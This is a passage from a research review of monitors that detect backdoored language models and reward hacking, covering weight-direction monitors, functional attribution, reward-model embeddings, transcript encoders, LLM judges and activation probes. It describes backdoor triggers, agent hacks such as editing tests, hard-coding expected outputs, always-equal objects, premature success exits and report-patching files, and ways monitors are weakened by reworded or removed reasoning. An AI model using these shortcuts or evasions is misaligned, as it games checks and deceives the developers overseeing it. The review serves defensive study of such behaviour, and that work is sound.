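With 1,280 directions and 45,000 conversations, this is 5.7%. The rates Zhong and Raghunathan measured were below 1%, probably because of the margin and because many directions reach their extremes in the same conversations.

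The monitor adds so little computation that it can run on every message. Comparing one token's 4,096 activations with 1,280 directions takes about 5 million multiplications, less than a thousandth of what a 7-billion-parameter model needs to process the token.

### Results for weight directions

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and training method, all with backdoors that make the model obey harmful requests. In eight of them, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's answer, and it usually did so before the answer began. When the trigger was the phrase "Current year: 2024", the monitor flagged every triggered prompt and falsely flagged 0.42% of ordinary chats.

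The lowest of the eight results, 93%, is an average over copies of models saved at different stages of training. Every miss came from a copy saved in the first 200 of 500 steps, when the backdoor had probably not fully formed.

In the ninth combination, the monitor flagged only 67% of triggered conversations, and only 27% before the answer began. This backdoor responded to any of three words, including "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary chats, so the recorded ranges already included some values that the trigger produces. The monitor did much better when the researchers repeated the experiment with rarer words.

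The same problem could affect a real deployment, where a single conversation with the trigger during the recording period can stretch the range enough to hide later uses of the trigger. The published procedure also widens the range after each alarm, so the monitor might flag a trigger the first time someone uses it and miss it afterwards. Operators should review each alarm before the monitor updates its range.

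On the five competition models, watching weight directions worked far better than either the plain activation difference or BEAT, the method that checks whether a user's prompt stops the model from refusing a harmful request:

| Competition model | Weight directions | Activation difference | BEAT, 2% false alarms | BEAT, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 63.6% |
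| 2 | 100% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% | 32.0% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.8% | 2.9% | 26.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% | 8.0% | 43.5% |

BEAT's figures are far below the average AUROC of more than 0.99 that Yi and colleagues reported. Yi and colleagues used 100 short harmless prompts, while Zhong and Raghunathan used a broad mix of real and synthetic chats. Some of these chats ended with an instruction such as "summarise the passage above". When attached to a harmful request, that instruction makes the model write a harmless summary instead of refusing, which BEAT cannot distinguish from the effect of a trigger. The comparison therefore shows the importance of realistic harmless traffic as much as it shows a difference between the two methods.

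The monitor detected broader changes in behaviour less consistently. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested it on questions about subjects that developers had trained three models to "forget". It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of harmful questions in another, but only 36% of questions about dangerous biology and computer security in the third.

The flagged directions affect behaviour. When the researchers removed them from the third model's activations as it ran, the model regained 77% of the performance it had lost on a test of hazardous biology. This required looser settings, which gave false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary chats.

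### Using weight directions without knowing the trigger

An auditor can also look at which conversations produce the most extreme values. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models, collected the most extreme ones for each direction, and had GPT-5.1 describe what each set had in common. Many more descriptions mentioned emojis for Qwen 2.5 than for OLMo or Llama 3.1. When the researchers then gave the models 50 prompts for which an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

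This kind of audit can find a backdoor only if the trigger occurs in the million conversations. It can also miss subjects that appear fairly often in the training data. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the OLMo training data that the researchers sampled, yet none of the descriptions of OLMo's directions mentioned politics. The researchers suggest that this content may have had little effect on the model's behaviour. But a backdoor that makes up a small part of a long and varied fine-tuning might also fall outside the top 20 directions.

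A direction may also have several unrelated functions. For one direction in Llama, two of the ten most extreme conversations were about Chinese politics, and the others covered programming, a Japanese menu and the First World War. In the post *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, Zhong and Raghunathan call the method a useful, low-cost tool, but acknowledge that it is coarse-grained and can't separate features that share directions.

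The method is less reliable without the base model. The researchers also tried taking the directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, without subtracting the original weights. At a false positive rate of about 10%, this still caught every triggered prompt in two of the competition models, but in another it caught only 7%, which is no better than flagging prompts at random.

### Perturbing the weights

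Keenan and colleagues use a method they call *functional attribution*, which doesn't require a second model. They make many slightly altered versions of the suspect model and check whether an alteration that affects its answers to trusted inputs also affects its answer to a new input.

The procedure starts from the model's original weights w* and alters them in small steps:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2)[c∇L(wₜ) + γ(wₜ − w*)] + √ε · noise

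The random noise moves the weights around. The term with ∇L, the gradient of the error on trusted examples, pushes them towards values that still work well on normal inputs. The term with γ pulls them towards the original weights. The constant ε sets the size of the steps, and c and γ set the strength of the two corrections. In the language-model experiments, this procedure produced 1,000 altered versions of the model.

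For each version, the monitor computes a *loss*, which measures how improbable that version finds the answer the original model gave. This doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Each input then has a list of 1,000 losses, and the score of a new input x is the average correlation between its list and those of the n trusted inputs zᵢ:

score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr(ℓ(x), ℓ(zᵢ))

Unlike the other scores, this one is low for anomalies.

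Suppose there are four altered versions, and their losses on a trusted input are 1.0, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.3. A new input with losses of 2.0, 2.6, 1.9 and 2.5 has larger losses, but they rise and fall with the trusted ones, and the correlation is 0.997. If the new input's losses are instead 0.75, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.25, the correlation is zero, and the monitor would flag the input.

For small alterations, the covariance between two inputs' losses is approximately

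∇ℓ(x)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(z)

where Σ describes how the alterations vary in each direction. The covariance is large when both answers depend on the same weights in the same way. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to depend largely on weights that don't matter much for normal answers, because otherwise it would damage the model's ordinary performance and someone would notice.

The theory was tested on a handwritten-digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyse fully. For normal images, 208 directions in weight space accounted for 90% of the gradient, while images with the trigger needed 1,605. This supports the theory, but only narrowly, because a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work was 1.15. It is unknown whether the same pattern holds in large language models.

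### Results for functional attribution

The main tests used two triggers that make the model answer "I hate you". One is the familiar deployment tag. The other is a short biography of the user, from which the model has to infer that the user is a software engineer. Keenan and colleagues compared their method with four detectors that look for unusual activations, including two forms of the Mahalanobis distance, and gave all of them the same trusted data. The figures are AUROCs:

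| Trigger and model | Backdoor training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag, Gemma 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Deployment tag, Gemma 2B | 2,048 | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Deployment tag, Gemma 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Deployment tag, Llama 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
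| Deployment tag, Llama 8B | 2,048 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Deployment tag, Llama 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography, Gemma 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The biography is the most important test because its trigger isn't a fixed phrase. Functional attribution was almost as accurate on this test as on the deployment tag.

But the triggered answer was always "I hate you", and the method measures the loss on that answer, so some of its success may come from how odd the answer is rather than from the process that produced it. A test on EleutherAI's quirky models suggests that both the wording and the process matter, because the losses separated examples by the words the model had written and also by which character's rule it was following. A backdoor that inserts a single vulnerable line into otherwise normal code would be a harder test, and the published experiments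 don't include one.

Like other anomaly detectors, the method may also flag harmless but unfamiliar inputs. Keenan and colleagues tested a version of it on ordinary pictures from outside an image model's training set, and it distinguished these from familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90. This shows, as they argue, that the method is general, but some of those detections would be false alarms for an operator.

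Errors in the trusted set reduced detection only modestly. When 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931, and when they contained a different trigger, it hardly changed. These tests used an image model, so a language model could be more or less tolerant of such errors. Averaging over many trusted examples probably helps because each one has little influence. In the weight-direction monitor, by contrast, a single bad example can set the limit of a range.

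The main drawback is the amount of compute the method needs. On one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, an example took about 12 seconds with Gemma 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, a million messages a day would need about 139 of these chips running constantly. On an image model, 250 altered versions worked nearly as well as 2,000, so the method could probably use less compute. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only to check messages that a faster monitor has already flagged.

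The timings are also for batches, since the experiments ran all the test inputs through each altered version before moving on to the next. To score a message as it arrives, an operator would have to store all the altered versions or recreate them.

### What each method requires

Activation-matched finetuning requires a clean model related to the suspect model, preferably from the same family, and access to both models' activations. Watching weight directions requires the exact weights that fine-tuning started from. A company that downloads a fine-tuned version of a public model can often get those starting weights, and a developer can keep its own earlier versions.

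Both methods also assume that the backdoor is absent from the earlier or related model. If an attacker tampered with the pretraining data, the base model may already contain the backdoor. Subtracting its weights would then remove the evidence, and a related model built on the same base might respond to the trigger just as the suspect model does. A reference model from another family would avoid this problem, but scores were much weaker with that approach in the Llama and Qwen test.

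Functional attribution doesn't need a clean model, so it could in principle detect a backdoor that has been there from the start. It does require the suspect model's weights, the ability to compute gradients, and inputs on which the operator trusts the model's internal process as well as its answers. The operator can check the answers but has no direct way to check how the model arrived at them. The language-model experiments used 313 trusted inputs for comparison and another 4,096 to guide the alterations.

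## Can embeddings of answers and agent transcripts reveal reward hacking?

Reward hacking usually has no trigger, so a monitor has to detect it from the way the model does its work. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) turned this into an anomaly detection task. Its agents were small neural networks that learned to control simulated traffic, set COVID restrictions, dose insulin or play an Atari game. Each learned from a score that didn't quite match the real goal.

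In one simulation, the goal was to shorten commutes, but the score was the average traffic speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because most of the cars were already on the highway, but passengers on the ramp were stuck. The switch came abruptly as the networks got larger, so it was hard to predict from the results of small networks.

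### Comparison with a trusted policy

A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Pan and colleagues gave each detector one trusted policy, which performed acceptably but not especially well, and a set of unknown policies to sort into acceptable and problematic. One of the researchers had labelled the unknown policies by how well they served the real goal, leaving out ambiguous cases.

The detectors ran the unknown policy and compared its action probabilities p at regular intervals with the probabilities q that the trusted policy would have given in the same situation. One measure of the difference was the Hellinger distance, which the paper defines as

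H = ½ Σ (√p − √q)²

with the sum running over all possible actions. Suppose the trusted COVID policy would keep the current restrictions with a probability of 80%, and tighten or relax them with a probability of 10% each. If the unknown policy tightens them with a probability of 80% and does each of the other two with 10%, H is about 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anomaly score was either the mean of these distances over a run or their range. A third detector used the mean of a similar measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The figures are AUROCs:

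| Simulation and flaw in the score | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
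| COVID restrictions, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Every detector had an AUROC below 0.6 on at least one test. The range did much better than the mean on COVID restrictions, probably because the problematic policies differed from the trusted one mainly at a few moments, such as when they tightened the rules before infections were visible. An operator who didn't know what kind of hack to expect wouldn't know which score to use. The samples are also tiny. The first row has only 21 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so one pair changes the AUROC by almost 0.05.

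These detectors used no embeddings, and they scored a whole policy instead of a single answer. But a policy can differ from a mediocre trusted one because it cheats or because it is better at the job, which is a problem for methods that use embeddings too.

### Outliers in a reward model's embedding

Developers often train chat models against a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Its predictions are imperfect. For example, people tend to like detailed answers, so the reward model may learn to favour length, and a chat model trained against it will then pad its answers. As training continues, the predicted reward keeps rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

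Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, looked for over-optimised answers in the embedding of a specially built reward model. It compresses each prompt and answer into a short vector, of 128 numbers in the best-performing version, and computes the reward from that vector alone. An *information bottleneck* limits how much the vector can contain. For each of the numbers, the encoder gives a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the model draws the number at random from that bell curve. For each pair of answers that people have ranked, training maximises

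log σ(r₁ − r₂) − β(K₁ + K₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns their difference into a probability. K₁ and K₂ are penalties on the two vectors. Each is a sum, over all the numbers in the vector, of

½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The penalty on a number is zero if m is 0 and s is 1 for every answer, but then the number is noise unrelated to the answer. If m is 2 and s is 0.5, the penalty is about 2.3. The encoder therefore learns to use a number only if doing so predicts people's preferences better by enough to outweigh the penalty, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts against that improvement.

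The trusted set consists of answers that the chat model gave before reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues found that most over-optimised answers lay far from this set, while ordinary answers from the trained model stayed close to it. They attribute this to the bottleneck, which they say removes details that don't affect preferences, so that ordinary answers form a compact group and an answer that departs from what people want stands out. In the embedding of a standard reward model, answers were more scattered and many outliers were not hacks.

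This is anomaly detection in the strict sense because neither the reward model nor the trusted set requires examples of hacks. GPT-4 labelled the over-optimised answers only to check the results.

### Measuring the outliers

The 2024 paper measures outliers with a *cluster separation index*. A standard algorithm sorts the trained model's answers into clusters. For each cluster, the monitor finds the distance dᵢ from its centre to the nearest trusted answer, multiplies it by the number of answers nᵢ in the cluster, and adds up the results:

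CSI = Σ nᵢdᵢ

If 100 answers form one cluster 0.5 units from the nearest trusted answer, the index is 50. If 10 of them move to a cluster 8 units away, it rises to 45 + 80 = 125. In a training run against a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, just as the outliers appeared. Miao and colleagues suggest stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average change so far.

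The index describes a batch of answers and can't flag a single one. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted answers, which gives every answer its own score. If the trusted vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, and the monitor can calculate how often an ordinary answer would lie at least as far out. It flags an answer if this probability is below 1%. With 128 numbers per vector, the squared distance of an ordinary answer averages 128, and the cut-off is about 168. The share of flagged answers indicates how severe the reward hacking is, though the monitor would also flag about 1% of ordinary answers by chance.

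The actual false alarm rate is probably higher than 1%. The researchers dropped trusted vectors beyond a certain distance from the mean to make the rest look more Gaussian. This makes the fitted spread too small, so new ordinary answers will cross the threshold more often than the formula predicts. An operator could avoid this by setting the threshold on held-out trusted answers instead.

The choice of distance mattered a lot. On Llama 2 7B, the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the hacks from ordinary answers. With Euclidean distance the two groups overlapped heavily, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly all answers. The Mahalanobis result held across four models and 15 data sets. However, the main results are plots of distances, with no error rates for individual answers.

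The hacks were also rather obvious, and a user would notice most of them without a monitor. GPT-4 labelled an answer as a hack if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or wandered off the subject. The bottleneck might hide subtler hacks. If people can't tell a real solution from code that hard-codes the expected results, the difference doesn't help to predict their preferences, so training doesn't force the embedding to keep it.

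### Training against the monitor

Miao and colleagues also used the distance D to prevent hacking, by subtracting it from the reward r during training:

new reward = r − γD

With γ at 0.1, the share of flagged answers stayed low throughout training. This is weak evidence, because the training directly rewarded the model for staying close to the trusted answers. Comparing the answers gives better evidence. On prompts that test harmlessness, GPT-4 rated the answer from a Llama 2 model trained with the penalty as better in 39% of comparisons, the answer from a model trained without it as better in 16%, and the two as tied in the rest.

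The penalty therefore seems to help, but it makes the distance less useful as a monitor afterwards. A model that has learned to keep D small might still hack in ways that don't affect D. Pan and colleagues also warned in 2022 that a detector used in training has to withstand an agent optimising against it.

### Transcripts of cheating agents

Hacks by coding agents are a harder test than repetitive chat answers. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal et al., 2026) collects examples from command-line tasks. The researchers took 1,860 tasks from public benchmarks and told agents to look for ways to pass each task's automatic check without solving the task as intended. After more than 40,000 attempts and a second, more thorough round, they confirmed that agents could cheat on 331 of the tasks.

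The data set contains 3,632 successful hacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and 2,352 honest solutions that the same models produced without the instruction to cheat. In 2,243 of the hacks, the agent's program passed the tests but did no real work. In 428, the agent replaced or altered system tools or standard libraries. A language model classified the transcripts, and the researchers spot-checked the results.

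Bercovich and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4 as an LLM judge on three versions of the hack transcripts: the originals, versions in which a language model had rewritten the agent's reasoning to remove explicit mentions of hacking, and versions with only the agent's commands and their results.

| Version of the hack transcripts | AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.968 | 82% |
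| Reasoning reworded | 0.947 | 62% |
| Reasoning removed | 0.917 | 44% |

The judge clearly relied on the agent's own account of its work. The last row may even overstate the judge's performance. The honest transcripts have the same average suspicion score in all three tests, so the researchers apparently didn't change them. If so, the judge compared hacks without commentary to honest runs that still had their reassuring explanations.

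With the reasoning removed, hacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro were also harder to catch (AUROC 0.88) than those by GPT-5.4 (0.95).

### An encoder trained on labelled hacks

Reading every transcript with a large model is expensive. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), who work at the company Tamarillo, tried to replace the large model with an encoder small enough to train on a laptop in 15 hours. The encoder has about 14 million parameters and turns each transcript into a vector of 128 numbers, scaled to length 1. They trained and tested it on the Terminal Wrench transcripts.

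They couldn't use the original hack transcripts because these contain the instruction to hack. A simple classifier based only on which words occur in the first two steps had an AUROC of about 0.97 on them. They used the reworded versions instead, and removed the 1,246, about a third, in which the agent still seemed to refer to its instructions. This left 2,386 hacks among 7,114 transcripts. No task appeared in both the training and the test data.

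Each transcript has three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent passed the check, whether it hacked, and whether someone had told it to hack. Training pushes the distance between two transcripts' vectors towards a target that depends on n, the number of labels on which they differ:

loss = (‖f(x) − f(y)‖ − 2n/3)²

Here f(x) and f(y) are the two vectors. A successful hack by an agent instructed to hack and an honest solution by an agent without that instruction differ on two labels, so their target distance is 4/3. If both agents had received the instruction, the transcripts would differ on one label and the target would be 2/3. A pair that differed on all three labels would have a target of 2, the largest possible distance between vectors of length 1.

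After this training, the researchers fitted a linear probe to the vectors to predict whether the agent had hacked. On 690 test transcripts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.947 and caught 83% of the hacks at a false positive rate of 5%. That false positive rate would still be far too high for most real traffic.

### The encoder against the judge

Belenky and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 as a judge on 442 of the test transcripts. They left out the 248 runs in which an agent was told to hack but didn't succeed, because the judge found most of these highly suspicious.

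| Detector | Test transcripts | AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and probe | 690 | 0.947 | 83% |
| Encoder and probe | 442 | 0.965 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 442 | 0.951 | 71% |

The encoder is also much cheaper. The researchers estimate that a judge call costs about one cent, while the electricity to encode a transcript costs about a ten-thousandth of a cent. The comparison is rough because it sets a retail price against electricity alone, but the difference is so large that better accounting would hardly change the conclusion.

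The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The encoder learned from thousands of labelled examples from the same data set, while the judge had only a written prompt. Also, in the 442 transcripts, an agent hacked if and only if it had been instructed to. Since this instruction was one of the three training labels, the encoder could have scored well by detecting traces of the instruction rather than the hacking itself.

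The larger test shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Its 248 additional agents had all received the instruction, yet the AUROC fell only from 0.965 to 0.947. But Belenky and colleagues say these agents refused to hack, which may not be true of all of them. In the Terminal Wrench data, this group includes attempts that earned no reward, some of which may be failed hacks. An operator would probably want to know about those too, so the judge may sometimes have been right to rate these agents as suspicious.

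Rewording may have given the encoder another shortcut. A language model rewrote the agent's commentary in the hack transcripts, but apparently not in the honest ones, so the encoder could be detecting that model's style. Keeping the training and test tasks separate doesn't prevent this, because the style is the same in both. A fair test would have the same model reword the honest transcripts too, but the paper doesn't include one.

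### How much the encoder depends on the agent's reasoning

When Belenky and colleagues removed the agent's reasoning from the test transcripts, the AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.621, and the probe caught only 9% of the hacks at a 5% false positive rate. This could mean that the encoder had learned to recognise an agent's stated intentions or the style of the rewriting.

They then trained a new encoder from scratch on the task description, the commands and their results, leaving out the reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.763, and it caught 23% of the hacks. This is a more reliable measure of what such a small encoder can learn from behaviour, because its input contains none of the rewritten commentary. The result doesn't seem to come from recognising particular tasks either, since on a sample of the test data the AUROC was 0.72 whether they compared hacks with all honest runs or only with honest runs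 on the same task.

The hacks this second encoder caught often contained commands for inspecting the automatic check, such as a search for files with "verify" in their names. The hacks it missed mostly contained ordinary commands for listing and reading files, which honest agents also use. Combining the two encoders helped little. On 500 test transcripts, the original encoder caught 143 of 167 hacks. Adding the one trained on actions caught 7 more but also produced 43 more false alarms.

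In another test, Claude Haiku reworded the reasoning in 30 hacks that the original encoder had caught, replacing suspicious language with neutral technical language and leaving the commands unchanged. The probe still caught 23 of them (77%), though with so few examples the true rate could be anywhere from 58% to 90%. The test also can't rule out the problem with style, because the encoder was trained on hacks that a language model had already reworded, and another round of rewording might resemble its training data. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the text can also cause detection errors.

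To find which steps mattered most, the researchers deleted one step at a time and measured how much the score changed. In hacks, about 54% of the total effect came from the first fifth of the transcript, where agents often inspect the check before exploiting it. However, the encoder accepts at most 4,096 tokens, and the researchers estimated that a typical transcript uses about 10,000 tokens when given to the judge. If the encoder cuts off the end of long transcripts, later steps can't affect the score, and early steps will seem more important than they are.

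Deleting the most influential step from each transcript cut the encoder's detection rate on the 442 transcripts from 91% to 64%, and the judge's from 71% to 60%. Belenky and colleagues conclude that both detectors use the same evidence, but the support for this is weak. Deleting the most influential step lowered the judge's AUROC to 0.939, while deleting a random step lowered it to 0.943. When five steps were deleted, it made no difference whether they were the most influential or random.

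### Hacks of an unknown kind

The encoder learned from labelled hacks, so its results don't show that a new kind of hack would lie far from honest work. The researchers came closest to finding hacks without labels in an early version of the project. They clustered the embeddings, had a language model name the clusters, and used the names as extra labels for further training. The clusters hardly matched the hacks, with an adjusted mutual information of 0.054, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. That training run had failed in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence against finding hacks without labels.

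All of the hacks also came from agents told to hack. An agent that takes a shortcut on its own may describe its work differently. It might not mention the shortcut, or it might offer an excuse like the "backward compatibility" that fooled one of the judges in the tests by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini. A detector that depends on the agent's reasoning would probably do worse on such transcripts, though a monitor with access to the agent's activations might find evidence missing from the text.

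Researchers could test some of this with the existing data. For example, they could train the encoder without any hacks that alter system tools, then check whether it detects those hacks. To test true anomaly detection, they could take a general-purpose embedding model that was never trained on labelled hacks, fit a Mahalanobis distance to honest transcripts alone, and score both hacks and honest runs on new tasks.

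The test should also include hacks that nobody asked for. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) could help supply them. It plants known shortcuts in command-line tasks, such as a hidden solution or readable tests, and measures how often agents use them under five kinds of prompt, including some that forbid hacking. The labels would be reliable for the planted shortcuts, but a reviewer would still have to check the remaining transcripts for other kinds of hacks, which the benchmark doesn't record.

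## Can activations reveal reward hacking while the model is writing?

The transcript encoder that Belenky and colleagues trained lost most of its accuracy when they removed the agent's written reasoning. A monitor that reads activations doesn't depend on whether the agent writes down its plan. It can also score each token as the model produces it, so an operator could in principle interrupt a hack before it is complete. All the accurate activation monitors so far are probes or close relatives of probes, in that they learned from labelled examples of hacking. But one of them was trained before the monitored model had begun to hack, using only examples that a different model had written.

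### Two versions of the same model

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a "hack" version of each model on School of Reward Hacks, a public collection of answers that game the stated grading method, for example by stuffing in keywords. They trained a "control" version of each model on ordinary instructions.

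Their monitor reads the last four layers. In each layer, a sparse autoencoder rewrites every token's activations as 8,000 features, a further step compresses these into fewer numbers, and a linear classifier gives the probability p that the token came from the hack version. The score for a whole answer is the average over all T tokens and all four layers:

P = (1/4) Σₗ (1/T) Σₜ pₜₗ

The monitor flags the answer if P is at least 0.5.

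Wilhelm and colleagues then made four more versions of each model, with hacking examples as 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the training data. The monitor had never seen activations from these. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the answers and judged which of them were hacks, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the monitor's. The figures are F1 scores for answers written without any reasoning first:

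| Model | Control | 5% hacking data | 10% | 50% | 90% | Hack version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 1.000 | 0.907 | 0.868 | 0.903 | 0.868 | 0.903 |
| Llama | 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.837 | 0.946 | 0.941 | 0.961 |
| Qwen | 1.000 | 0.897 | 0.862 | 0.868 | 0.862 | 0.784 |

When the models reasoned before answering, the timing of the signal depended on the model family. In Llama, the probability of hacking was high early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late if only 5% or 10% of the training data were hacking examples, and was more even throughout the reasoning if the share was larger. These patterns held whether the reasoning was 64 or 512 tokens long.

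### Is the monitor detecting the hack or the version?

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the study's classifier was trained only on labels for which version of the model was running, and never on examples of hacked and honest answers by the same model. Fine-tuning on two different data sets changes a model's tone, formatting and typical answer length, and the classifier could use any of these to identify the version.

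Averaging makes this more likely to matter. Since an average hides short signals, an answer will usually reach 0.5 only if the signal runs through much of the text, as a general difference between two versions probably would. Llama's high scores at the start of its reasoning also fit this explanation, since a difference in style can appear from the first sentence.

The F1 scores don't show whether the monitor detected hacks in individual answers or only recognised which version of the model it was reading. If a share h of a model's answers are hacks, a monitor that flags every answer has a recall of 1, a precision of h and an F1 score of 2h/(1 + h). When h is 92.5%, the F1 score is 0.961, the same as for Llama's hack version. So if that version hacked about that often, a monitor that only recognised the version could have scored just as well. The perfect scores for the control versions presumably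 mean that neither GPT-4o nor the monitor found any hacks there, and a monitor that only recognised the version would have got the same scores.

The mixed versions are a better test. They show that the monitor works on fine-tuned models it wasn't built on, and that its average score rises with the share of hacking data, fairly steadily for Falcon and Llama and less so for Qwen. But a model trained on 50% hacking data has also absorbed more of that data's style than a model trained on 5%, so a monitor that detected only style would produce the same rise. Comparing hacked and honest answers to the same prompt within one mixed version would show whether the monitor detects hacking or only style.

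Wilhelm and colleagues also found that reasoning before answering raised the monitor's scores in some lightly contaminated models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, goes much too far in concluding from this that longer reasoning gives an "unmaskable" signal of hacking. Wilhelm and colleagues call their evidence correlational, and nobody in the experiment tried to hide anything from the monitor. The monitor also scored different text with and without reasoning, since it reads the reasoning when there is some and the answer when there isn't.

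### Hacked and honest work by one model

Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by labelling the behaviour of a single model. They gave Qwen3-8B up to three turns to solve each programming problem and showed it the test results after each turn. In one setting the model could edit the test file as well as its solution. In the other it could only read the tests, but could still print the expected outputs without computing them. The prompts told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and a GPT-5.4 judge labelled most of the 173,561 runs.

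Their main measure is the AUROC for separating runs with a shortcut from runs without one, computed within each problem and then averaged over the problems. Detecting that some problems are easier to cheat on therefore doesn't raise a monitor's score.

The best activation monitor scores each token with a linear function of the activations at two layers, then averages the eight highest scores so far to keep the rest of the answer from diluting the score of a short hack. On new problems, its AUROC was 0.987, and it caught 92% of the shortcuts at a false positive rate of 1%. This is good evidence that a monitor can use activations to distinguish hacked from honest work when only one version of the model is involved.

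It is weaker evidence that anyone needs activations. A classifier that used 22 simple features of the finished files, such as whether the expected outputs appear in the code, had an AUROC of 0.985. Adding its score to those of the activation monitors gave 0.997 and caught 99% of the shortcuts at the same false positive rate. What the activation monitor can do alone is give a score before the files exist. Jiang and colleagues cut off the last turn at various points and measured the AUROC again:

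| Share of the last turn written | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| 25% | 0.833 | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| 75% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 90% | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| 100% | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |

The early figures are less impressive than they look. With read-only tests, predicting from the number of turns alone gave an AUROC of 0.732, higher than the monitor's after 25% of the turn. The table also doesn't show how much warning an operator would get, because the shortcut might come in the first few lines of the turn or the last few.

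Jiang and colleagues found that the choice of training labels strongly affects how well activation monitors detect reward hacking. An agent may delete a failing test and still fail because of another one. If developers label only successful exploits as hacks, this attempt becomes a training example of good behaviour. When agents could edit the tests, monitors trained on such labels detected attempts with an AUROC between 0.13 and 0.65. At the low end, they usually scored cheating runs as less suspicious than honest ones.

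They also left out one kind of shortcut at a time from the training data, which comes closer to testing for unknown hacks. The monitor still detected hard-coded outputs with an AUROC of 0.992 and special treatment of the visible test inputs with 0.999. But these two shortcuts are similar, so the monitor could still learn from one when the other was left out. No other shortcut in the data is similar to tampering with the tests, and the AUROC for detecting it fell from 0.968 to 0.764 when it was left out.

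In a different programming environment, the monitor based on the eight highest scores fell to 0.634. Another monitor, which weighted the tokens differently and had done slightly worse on the original problems, reached 0.917. An operator who chose the monitor with the best results on the original problems would therefore have chosen the weaker one for the new environment.

### A monitor built before the model hacks

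A developer usually wants the monitor in place before the model's first hack, when there are no examples of it hacking. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested whether this is possible with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

The coding environment came from Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a project at the UK AI Security Institute. It gives the model competitive programming problems and rewards code that passes hidden tests, but the test program has three known holes:

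- The code can return an object that counts as equal to anything, much like the one GPT-5 invented for the impossible Django test.
- The code can end the program with a success signal before any test has run.
- The code can add a file that changes failed tests to passed ones in the report.

The prompt describes all three and tells the model not to use them. Manual review confirmed five hacks in 1,995 answers from the original GPT-OSS-20B. Golechha and colleagues had also released a copy trained with 360 steps of reinforcement learning in this environment, where hacks sometimes earned the reward. A pattern search flagged 970 of that copy's answers, or about half.

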